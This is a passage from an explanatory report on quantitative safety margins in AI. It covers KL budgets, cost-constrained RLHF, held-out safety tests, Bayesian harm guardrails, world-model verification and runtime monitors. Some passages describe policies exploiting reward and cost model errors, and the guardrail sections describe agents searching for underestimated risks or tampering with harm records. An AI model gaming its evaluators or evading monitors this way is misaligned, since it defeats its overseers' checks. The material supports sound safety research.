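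Zhang and colleagues studied the Rényi divergences, a family of measures indexed by order. Higher orders penalize large ratios more. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and order 2 is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. Infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so a budget of that order is the quantilizer's cap. The table gives the highest probability a rare event can reach under a budget of 2.3 nats (ln 10) in each measure.

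| Probability under the base policy | KL (order 1) | Chi-squared (order 2) | Ratio cap (infinite order) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 20% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 1 in a billion | 13% | 0.0095% | 0.000001% |

The protection isn't free, since the same number of nats also permits less useful change at a higher order.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any order above 1, a fixed budget puts a finite limit on how far the average reward can rise. They assume that the chance of a reward above t falls at least as fast as an exponential of some power of t. That power can be below 1, which allows some heavy tails but not ones like 1/t³. The bound applies to the reward model's own score, so it doesn't show that the answers are good.

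Researchers made a reward model's tail artificially heavy by raising its scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the result. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi divergence penalties of orders 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. Some of this benefit may have come from a larger penalty, because all the runs used β = 1 and a Rényi divergence never decreases with its order.

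### How developers choose the budget

None of these results gives a developer a number to use for a new model. Kwa and colleagues describe the common procedure of picking a target KL divergence and adjusting β during training. If the target is 6 nats and the policy has reached 8, the algorithm raises β until the policy moves back. Developers usually choose the target from experience. Laidlaw and colleagues found no clear theoretical rule for setting the strength of a KL penalty and tried a wide range of values.

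Developers need an evaluator other than the reward model to stop near the peak, such as people making fresh comparisons or a stronger model. They can save versions of the policy at several distances and keep the one the evaluator rates highest. The more versions they compare, the more they also select for the evaluator's errors.

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model on them and continue training the policy with it, much as robot engineers measure the gap again after each controller change. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a distance d into k rounds adds b·d·ln k to the gold score, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The paper did not test these assumptions.

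If the distances do add up, the guarantee about rare events weakens. Two rounds of 4 nats each cover a distance of 2 apiece, so the total distance is 4 and the KL divergence from the original policy is 16 nats. This exceeds the 13.8 nats needed to make a one-in-a-million event certain, but a developer who restarts the count with each round may not notice that the total is so high.

### Reasoning models trained without a KL term

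Since 2025, some published recipes for training models to reason have dropped the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning. This is plausible because the recipe is designed for chains of up to 16,384 tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a chain of that length would come to 164 nats, which is more than any budget that gives useful protection would permit.

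The recipe also replaces the learned reward with a simple rule. The policy solves mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and the rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. This narrows the gap instead of leaving a margin for it, just as fixed-point arithmetic narrows the gap caused by rounding. The rule compares two whole numbers, so it doesn't become less reliable when the policy writes in an unfamiliar style.

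The remaining restriction, called clipping, stops the algorithm from rewarding the policy for making a token more than 1.28 times as likely as it was before the current round of updates. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far, since ten rounds at 1.28 multiply the probability by about 12. A model trained with the full recipe scored 50 percent on a mathematics competition, while the same base model trained with GRPO, an earlier algorithm, scored 30 percent. The paper lists what each technique contributed but leaves out dropping the KL term, so the effect of that step alone is unknown.

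*UloRL* (2025) also removes the KL penalty when training on even longer outputs. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default method, with a reward based only on whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

Developers who train without a KL budget also lose its guarantee about events that the reward ignores. A rule that checks only the final numerical answer does not penalize insults, invented sources or faulty reasoning along the way. Even if the base policy rarely produced these, nothing in the objective keeps them rare. Developers have to test whether these problems have become more common, or add another restriction, such as a limit on a learned harm score.

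### New prompts and sampling settings

A developer measures the KL divergence on particular prompts with particular sampling settings. The measured value no longer applies once users send other prompts or an operator changes the settings.

Suppose the KL divergence averaged 1 nat over the training prompts, and 1 percent of those prompts were about medicine. The divergence on the medical prompts could have averaged as high as 100 nats without breaking the budget. If a hospital then uses the model only for medical questions, the developer's figure doesn't guarantee that the divergence is small there. The budget set no limit for kinds of prompts that were absent from training.

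The base policy may be less trustworthy on unfamiliar prompts. It learned to imitate people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that in new situations a good imitator will give some probability to actions those people would never take, because it lacks the evidence to exclude them. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability while using little of the KL budget. If a new situation raises the base policy's probability p of such an action from one in a million to one in a hundred, a budget of 1 nat permits the action up to 36 percent of the time instead of 9.5 percent.

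Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised imitator, after a simple event that has never happened before, some policy gets close to the highest possible reward with a small KL divergence from the imitator, however careful the people it imitates were. More training data helps extremely slowly. Present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it, but an experiment with the language model Mixtral gave results that the researchers call bad, though not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but they could not test it because nobody can yet compute it for a realistic system.

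Sampling settings can make a model behave differently in use than it did when checked, even on familiar prompts. Many operators lower the *temperature*, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token. Suppose the base policy refuses a request with probability 0.51 and complies with probability 0.49, and training swaps the two figures. At temperature 1 the two policies are almost the same, with a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats, but at temperature zero the base policy always refuses and the trained policy always complies.

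Other settings can reduce a risk. DAPO's developers tested their model with top-p set to 0.7, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach 70 percent of the probability. This removes most rare tokens, but it also makes a token with a probability of 72 percent certain. To get a KL figure that applies to the deployed system, developers would have to sample answers with the operator's settings and prompts, then compare the answers' probabilities with those under the original base policy. They would have to repeat this whenever the operator changed the settings or prompts.

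## Tightened harm limits in reinforcement learning from human feedback

A KL budget limits how far training can move a language model, but it treats harmful and harmless changes alike. Developers can also train a separate model to score harm and require the average score of the language model's answers to stay under a limit. They can only estimate that average from a sample of answers, so they need a margin in case the sample looks safer than the model is. This margin has a simple formula, but it covers only sampling error, which is one of several ways the estimate can be wrong.

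### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

If someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is the more helpful answer and a refusal is the safer one. People asked to pick the better answer must weigh helpfulness against safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by having crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and for harm, and label each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model classifies an answer as harmful if its cost is above zero.

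Ideally, every answer would cost zero or less. The researchers considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

average cost + d ≤ 0.

A positive d creates a margin by lowering the threshold for the average cost from 0 to −d. The algorithm maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. It adjusts λ during training, raising it while the average cost is too high so that harm counts for more. Three rounds of this training reduced the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful from 53.08 to 2.45 percent for Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, on the researchers' evaluation prompts.

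Safe RLHF does not limit the probability that the finished model exceeds the cost limit. The idea of limiting such a probability comes from older work on reinforcement learning. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm whose probability of returning a policy worse than a chosen baseline is at most δ. If there is too little evidence to meet that bound, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

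In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended this to other harms that a user can define and measure. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*. In 200 simulated trials of diabetes treatment, their algorithm never returned an insulin policy that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

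### Pessimistic training and a held-out test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combined the two approaches. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train the model for helpfulness, with a KL penalty, while keeping the mean cost plus K standard deviations at or below the limit τ.
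3. Have the trained model answer the held-out prompts, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. Return the model if the bound is at or below τ, and otherwise return "no solution found".

The training threshold is deliberately stricter than the test threshold, because a model trained exactly to the limit would usually fail the test. Training also favours models that happen to look safe on the training prompts, and the stricter threshold helps compensate for this. With 4,000 held-out prompts and 90 percent confidence, the test requires a margin of about 0.02 standard deviations, while training in batches of 128 answers requires about 0.5 by the paper's formula for K.

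By the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. Such a model can pass only if the upper bound falls below its true average cost, which happens at most a fraction δ of the time. The proof assumes the held-out prompts are independent random draws from the prompts users will send. It also assumes the sample mean follows a bell curve, which is usually reasonable for large samples but rarely exact. Thomas and colleagues (2019) call algorithms that rely on such assumptions "quasi-Seldonian".

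δ limits the chance that an unsafe model passes the safety test, so the share of returned models that are unsafe can be higher than δ. Suppose δ is 10 percent and a developer runs the procedure 100 times, but training is so poor that 90 of the models are slightly over the harm limit. On average, up to 9 of these would pass. If 9 do, and the 10 safe models also pass, 9 of the 19 returned models are unsafe.

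A result of "no solution found" also counts as safe under the theorem. If a developer then releases the base model instead, the release is only as safe as that model, and Alpaca-7B was very harmful.

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF on three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. They first trained the models on the Alpaca dataset to follow instructions, and trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a public set of comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. To check the theorem, they ran the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with τ = 0 and δ = 10 percent, and it never returned an unsafe model.

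That result fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it. Even if the runs were fully independent, 30 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Every model also passed the held-out test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

In a second experiment, on Llama 3.2-3B, the researchers tried five limits with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 other prompts, a GPT-4 model judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. It also judged HC-RLHF's answers more helpful, by 55 to 30, so the margin did not visibly reduce helpfulness.

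### Calculating the margin

Chittepu and colleagues used Student's t-test for the upper bound, but they also describe an alternative that does not need the bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that every cost lies in a known range from a to b. With m held-out prompts, the margin is

(b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

Suppose harm scores run from 0 to 1, the average must stay below 0.10, and the developer wants 95 percent confidence from 1,000 held-out prompts. The margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 0.039, so the tightened threshold is 0.061. A model with a measured average of 0.05 passes, and one with 0.08 fails even though its true average is probably below 0.10. With 4,000 prompts, the margin halves to 0.019 and the threshold rises to 0.081. Halving the margin again would take 16,000 prompts.

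Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful for strict limits. To certify an average below 0.01, a developer would need about 15,000 prompts even if every answer scored zero for harm. If each answer is classed only as harmful or harmless, the developer can use the sample-size formula for reactors and reach the same conclusion from 299 harmless answers in a row.

The t-test usually gives a smaller margin because it uses the spread of the measured costs. If their standard deviation is 0.2, the margin for 1,000 prompts is about 0.010 instead of 0.039. But the sample may not reveal the true spread. Suppose one answer in 2,000 has a cost of 1,000 and all others cost nothing, so the true average is 0.5. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 61 percent chance of containing no costly ones. In that case the t-test gives a margin of zero and the model passes, although its true average is above the limit of 0.10.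 Hoeffding's inequality would require a margin of 39 for this range of costs, so no model could pass.

### Misjudged harm and unfamiliar prompts

The 0.039 margin covers only random variation in which 1,000 prompts were chosen, not errors in the cost model. A developer who thinks the cost model could understate the average by up to 0.03 should subtract that too, which lowers the threshold from 0.061 to 0.031.

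Cost models make many mistakes. One that Dai and colleagues trained on all three rounds of data agreed with the crowdworkers' safety labels in 85.83 percent of test cases. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B with both a cost model and GPT-4. The cost model rated 90.58 percent of the answers safe, while GPT-4 rated only 51.16 percent safe. The two evaluations used different sets of prompts, so disagreement between the cost model and GPT-4 explains only part of the difference.

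The limit in HC-RLHF is also hard to interpret. Comparisons between answers determine only differences in cost, since adding 5 to every cost would leave all predicted preferences unchanged. Dai and colleagues used safety labels to place zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues left out that part of the training, so an average cost below zero in their experiments has no clear meaning in terms of actual harm.

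Training can also exploit errors in the cost model, as it does with a reward model, and the held-out test cannot reveal this if it uses the same cost model. Developers could have people label the held-out answers instead. If the labelers called at most 61 of 1,000 answers harmful, Hoeffding's inequality would give 95 percent confidence that they would call fewer than 10 percent harmful overall. Human labeling is slower, and it is still imperfect, since Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with each other about safety only 66.53 percent of the time.

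The guarantee also no longer applies when the mix of prompts from users differs from the mix in the held-out set, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model's average harm score is 0.5 on dangerous topics and 0.05 on everything else. If 2 percent of the held-out prompts are about dangerous topics, the overall average is 0.059 and the model passes. If 20 percent of real users' prompts are about dangerous topics, the average is 0.14, which is over the limit of 0.10.

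*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) shows that such guarantees can fail. It tested several methods for keeping a language model's error rate below a set level. With medical questions in a non-random order, two of the methods exceeded a 20 percent limit in all ten runs. The paper's own method, whose guarantee is designed to hold throughout the stream of questions, never exceeded the limit.

### Severe harm behind a low average

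A model can meet a limit on average harm even when many of its answers are unsafe, because very safe answers offset them. Peng and colleagues give the example of a model with a harm score of −10 on one prompt and 5 on another. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero, but half its answers are unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". In one experiment, they started with a model that was under the limit on average although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make it safer.

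The remedy is to count every negative cost as zero, so that very safe answers cannot offset harmful ones. GPT-4 rated 72.03 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers safe after training with this change, compared with 51.16 percent after Safe RLHF.

Even without negative costs, an average of 0.05 can mean that every answer is slightly objectionable or that one in 20 is as harmful as the scale allows. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) found that one algorithm in simulated navigation tasks had an average cost of 19 per run, within its budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. The other nine tenths must therefore have averaged less than 6.

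*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of the trained model's costs with that of the base policy. Ideally, the trained model's cost would be lower at every percentile. The condition the paper imposes is weaker, because it adds up the improvements and ignores percentiles that get worse. A model could meet it by lowering the cost of the least harmful half of its answers by 20, even if its worst answers became more harmful.

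Developers can reduce this problem by giving the most harmful answers more weight. The cost model rated 97 percent of answers as safe for a version that counted only the most harmful ones, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, this version's advantage was within the variation between training runs. A GPT-4 model rated this version's answers better in 28.6 percent of cases and Safe RLHF's better in 24.9 percent.

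### Testing until a model passes

The theorem's guarantee covers only one test. Developers whose model fails will probably change something and try again, and each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, as with repeated sets of reactor runs. Thomas and colleagues warned in 2015 that testing just two candidates can double the error rate from δ to 2δ. Suppose a developer trains 20 models, all slightly over the limit, and tests each on new prompts at 95 percent confidence. The chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

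Dividing δ by the number of planned tests solves this, but using new prompts alone does not. If δ is 5 percent and 20 tests are planned, each test may have an error rate of 0.25 percent. The Hoeffding margin for 1,000 prompts then grows only from 0.039 to 0.055. Developers who don't know how many attempts they will need can allow 2.5 percent for the first, 1.25 percent for the second, and keep halving so that the total stays below 5 percent.

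Reusing held-out prompts is safe under this correction if the developers learn only that a model failed. If they read the harmful answers and train the next model to avoid them, its score on those prompts no longer predicts its score on others. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains that the possible error for k models and n test cases grows roughly as √(ln k / n) if the developers choose the models independently of the test results, and up to √(k/n) if they don't. For 100 models and 1,000 prompts, the possible errors are about 0.07 and 0.32, ignoring constant factors. The paper adds that popular benchmarks have remained much more reliable than in the worst case, and suggests similarity between models as one explanation.

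The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using each for only one round of final tests. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) developed a way to reuse a single test set. It draws on differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single test case can affect the results that developers see.

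Developers may also check the results while a test is running and stop as soon as they look good. *E-values* allow for this. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes them as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis at fair odds. To test whether a model gives harmful answers at least 10 percent of the time, a developer starts with 1 dollar, multiplies it by 1.056 after each harmless answer and halves it after each harmful one. If the harm rate is 10 percent or more, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. A safe model can reach 20 dollars with 56 harmless answers in a row. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values to let auditors choose the next cases based on earlier results.

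This corrects for checking one model repeatedly, but a developer who tries several models still needs a stricter threshold. With 20 candidates, the developer would have to require 400 dollars from each, or 111 harmless answers in a row.

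## Guardrails that reject actions by a cautious estimate of harm

A limit on a chatbot's average harm still allows individual answers to be dangerous. A guardrail checks each action an AI system proposes, just before the system carries it out, and blocks the ones that look too risky. Nobody can safely test a dangerous action by trying it, so the guardrail needs a model of the world to estimate the harm. Some researchers propose building the safety margin into that model by using the most pessimistic theory that still fits the evidence.

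### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to designs with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, for example by requiring that the chance of a collision stay below one in a million per trip. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper bound on the chance that it does not.

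The paper argues that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely may do worse if other drivers start driving more aggressively around it.

The world model is the checked abstraction here. The verifier has to relate a network's outputs to their consequences, which it can only do inside the model. The proofs about neural networks described earlier only relate inputs to outputs. The gap is the difference between the chance of harm in the model and in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this gap with a formula: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. As with the per-step error bounds for robots, the guarantee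 weakens as the plan gets longer, and using it requires knowing ε.

### Using a plausible but pessimistic theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out the mathematics of one such guardrail. The guardrail's world model is a set of competing theories, each of which gives a probability for every possible observation and a probability of harm for every possible action.

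The guardrail starts by giving each theory a weight, called its prior. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of that observation under the theory, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Theories that predict well gain weight. The updated weight is called the posterior.

The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the member who is right is in the minority. Acting on the highest estimate of harm from any member is always safe, but it could let a single crank block every action. The guardrail therefore ignores theories with very little weight. It ranks the theories by weight and counts one as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. It then takes the highest estimate of harm among the plausible theories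 and rejects the action if this exceeds a threshold C.

The following toy example has three theories about a single action.

| Posterior weight | Chance of harm | Plausible if α is at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 1/3 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 |

The weighted average of the three estimates is 11 percent. With α = 0.05, all three theories are plausible and the cautious estimate is 90 percent. With α = 0.2, the third theory drops out and the estimate falls to 5 percent. If C is 10 percent, a guardrail that used the plain average would reject the action, but one that used the cautious estimate with α = 0.2 would allow it, because it excludes the theory that accounts for about four fifths of the average risk. Whether this method is more cautious than the plain average therefore depends on α.

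### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem covers data in which each observation may depend on earlier observations and on the AI system's earlier actions. It requires the set of theories to be countable (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and to include the true theory, with a prior above zero. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is never below the true chance of harm.

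The proof resembles the betting argument behind e-values. It uses the ratio of the true theory's prior to its current weight. This ratio starts at 1 and does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. For example, if the true theory starts with a weight of 1 percent, its weight has at most a 5 percent chance of ever falling to 0.05 percent. Any α below 0.0005 therefore keeps the true theory among the plausible theories with at least 95 percent probability.

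The guarantee holds for all actions and all times at once. As long as the true theory stays plausible, even an agent that searches through millions of actions won't find one whose danger the guardrail underestimates. So in principle this margin covers an adversarial gap, unlike a margin based on random tests.

The guardrail has to be very cautious. If the developers start with a million equally weighted theories, 95 percent confidence requires an α below 0.00000005, so a theory with almost no support can block an action. Adding theories makes it more likely that the set includes the true one, but it also lowers each theory's prior, so α has to shrink further.

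For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a result that needs no α. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by that theory's estimate of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. In the toy example, the products are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.09, so the guardrail uses the third theory's estimate of 90 percent. After enough observations, the estimate chosen this way is never below the true chance of harm, because the true theory ends up with nearly all the weight. The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough. It also assumes that no two theories make identical predictions and that every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. Bengio and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic, and an agent whose actions change what it sees next would normally violate it.

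### An experiment with an exploding slot machine

The researchers tested the guardrails in a simulated game where an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options. Each option has a random subset of the same ten features, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. The guardrail has 1,024 theories, one for each possible list, all with the same prior. The reward is the number of listed features the option has, plus random noise. If the reward exceeds a set level, an explosion ends the game. The agent prefers options with high expected rewards, which are also more likely to cause an explosion. A game lasts at most 25 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 games.

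With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Allowing more risk increased the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 explosions eventually ended so many games early that the reward began to fall. At intermediate values of α, the cautious guardrail performed about as well as one that used the plain weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The researchers also used the rule for independent data, even though its assumptions did not hold here. It was about as conservative as a low α.

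The experiment also included a "cheating" guardrail that was given the true theory. With this guardrail, there were almost no explosions when C was small enough, but many at C = 0.1. A 10 percent risk in each of 25 rounds adds up to a 93 percent risk over the game. To keep the risk for the whole game below 5 percent, C would have to be about 0.2 percent, so developers need to know roughly how many decisions the system will make before they can choose C.

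In this game, the theorem gives 95 percent confidence only if α is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing once α reaches 1/1,024. Overall, the estimates were at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem required. But among actions with a true risk of 50 percent, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. A developer who checked only the overall rate would have missed this, because the overestimates came mostly from safer actions.

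### Estimating the weights and recognising harm

With 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate every weight exactly, but this is impossible for a realistic model of the world. A co-author introducing the paper on the Alignment Forum described it as "basically maths plus some toy experiments" that assume someone already has a machine for calculating the weights.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights. In a blog post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that such estimates can converge to the exact weights as computing power increases, which would make the guardrail safer. But this does not bound the error of any particular network. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and put methods that only converge in the limit at level 6. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where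 developers know how much remains unchecked after a finite time. Estimating the weights also weakens the protection against search, since an agent could look for actions where the network's error is large. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems.

The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. The theories can include different interpretations of a written rule, in which case the guardrail uses the most pessimistic plausible one. A harder problem is that one theory may predict when harm occurs while another predicts when someone *records* harm. The two make the same predictions until the recording fails, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, both probably stay plausible until then. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. This matters because the records would favour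 the wrong theory after a successful attempt.

### If none of the theories is true

All these results assume that the set contains the true theory. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, argues that for a system with open-ended uses, checking this assumption amounts to checking that the system's world model is good enough, which is the safety problem the guardrail was supposed to solve.

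Bengio and colleagues' appendix shows how the guardrail can underestimate risk, using a process like tossing a coin. Suppose heads means harm and the coin is fair, but the guardrail has only two theories, that heads comes up 40 percent of the time or 60 percent. With α = 0.05, it drops the 60 percent theory whenever tails outnumber heads by at least 8. It then estimates the risk at 40 percent, below the true 50 percent. The chance of this error is about 24 percent after 100 tosses and 47 percent after 10,000. More data makes the error more likely, and a smaller α only delays it.

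When the data are independent, the weight gathers on the theories closest to the truth, where closeness is measured by how well a theory predicts the observations as a whole. A rare disaster contributes almost nothing to that measure, so a theory that predicts ordinary days very well can rank among the closest even if it is badly wrong about the disaster.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, extends this objection, arguing that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and that the physical world is not one. Engineers used formal verification to check for internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software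 would still leave about 80 percent of the risk.

Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We are therefore far from being able to predict from first principles whether a new virus would harm people. Someone would also have to confirm that the actual machine matches the one in the proof.

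A commenter on the essay replies that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That requires a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no simulated human bodies. The commenter seems right about this example, but concedes that the guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one approach among several but argues that many papers substantially overclaim.

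Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that any AI system powerful enough to be seriously dangerous would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The first point is hard to dispute. The second is weaker, because an accurate model could exist inside an AI system without being in a form people can check. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable.

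### Imprecise probabilities and broader models

A guardrail can allow for a flawed model by using ranges of probabilities instead of single values. In the toy example, suppose the developers don't trust the third theory's weight of 0.1 and say only that it lies between 0.05 and 0.2. If the other two theories keep their 2-to-1 ratio, the average risk lies between 7 and 20 percent, and a cautious guardrail uses 20 percent. Ranges suit what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a precise probability.

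Developers can also make the model deliberately broad. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing this for people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict. The model lists a set of things each person might do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them. Suppose a car's model assumes that a pedestrian at the kerb steps out 2 percent of the time, and that the car would hit 1 in 20 of those who do, so the risk is 0.1 percent. If the model allows any rate up to 10 percent, the verifier has to use the highest risk, 0.5 percent. For the result to hold, the true rate only has to fall within that range.

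Allowing for a broad range of events works like constraint tightening for robots, and it can likewise block useful actions. If the model allows pedestrians to step out at any moment, the car may never be able to drive past one. Bengio and colleagues have no bound on how much useful activity their guardrail would block, though they suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help. The range also covers only the kinds of events that someone included, so allowing for any number of careless pedestrians does not prepare the car for a load falling off a lorry.

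### Monitors that check the model during use

A monitor can compare the model with what happens and stop the system when the two diverge. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the verifier covers a defined set of conditions, such as certain roads and weather. Monitors check that these conditions still hold. If the conditions are about to fail, a backup system takes over, which has fewer goals and assumes less about its surroundings.

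Monitors work best on assumptions that someone can check before any harm occurs. Fog, for example, is visible before it causes a crash. Waiting for accidents to find out whether the model is wrong is much less useful. Suppose the model predicts a serious accident once in 1,000 trips and the true rate is once in 100. The first accident happens, on average, on the 100th trip. Even that would be weak evidence against the model, which gives a 9.5 percent chance of at least one accident in 100 trips. A second accident by the 200th trip would be much stronger evidence, since the model gives two accidents in 200 trips a chance of under 2 percent.

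A monitor also needs a safe state to switch to. In the slot machine game, the game ended when the guardrail rejected every option. A car can usually pull over, but an AI system that balances a power grid can't stop. Its backup controller has to keep the grid running, so the safety argument also depends on the backup's model.

### ARIA and LawZero in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, ARIA (2025) announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems for this purpose because general ones were improving quickly.

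In *Safeguarded AI*, a document from May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, writes that the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The tools are meant to handle imprecise probabilities, and the revised plan includes monitors that check whether observations are consistent with the model. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

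Its first applications are in cybersecurity, a sensible place to begin because a program's behaviour depends mostly on rules that people wrote down. A model of a program is therefore closer to reality than a model of a virus or a crowd. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But success in cybersecurity would provide little evidence about guardrails for an AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company.

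Bengio has continued the other line of work at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025. Its planned system, Scientist AI, would predict and explain without having goals of its own. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), it would also serve as a guardrail for other AI agents by estimating the chance that an action causes harm and blocking those that are too risky. On 2 July 2026, LawZero announced a mathematical safety case for the predictor in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The safety case addresses whether the system that estimates harm is honest, which the 2024 theorems leave open. The guardrail would still need a world model that covers the harms in question.

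Bengio now believes the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to the summary of an interview Robert Wiblin recorded with him in April 2026. The summary also mentions critics who doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and expect it to arrive too late, because leading AI systems are advancing so quickly and are so expensive to match. Bengio does not think a technical solution is enough. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is why LawZero has also set up a prominent board to oversee its work.

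## Classifier cutoffs and the launch of Claude Fable 5

Companies that already sell chatbots use a simpler guardrail than the one Bengio and colleagues proposed, called a safety classifier. This is a separate AI model, usually a small one, that scores a request or an answer for signs of harm. The system blocks anything that scores above a cutoff. The classifier needs many examples of harmful and harmless text, but no theory of how an action leads to harm. Its developers can leave a safety margin by lowering the cutoff, so the system also blocks requests that are probably harmless.

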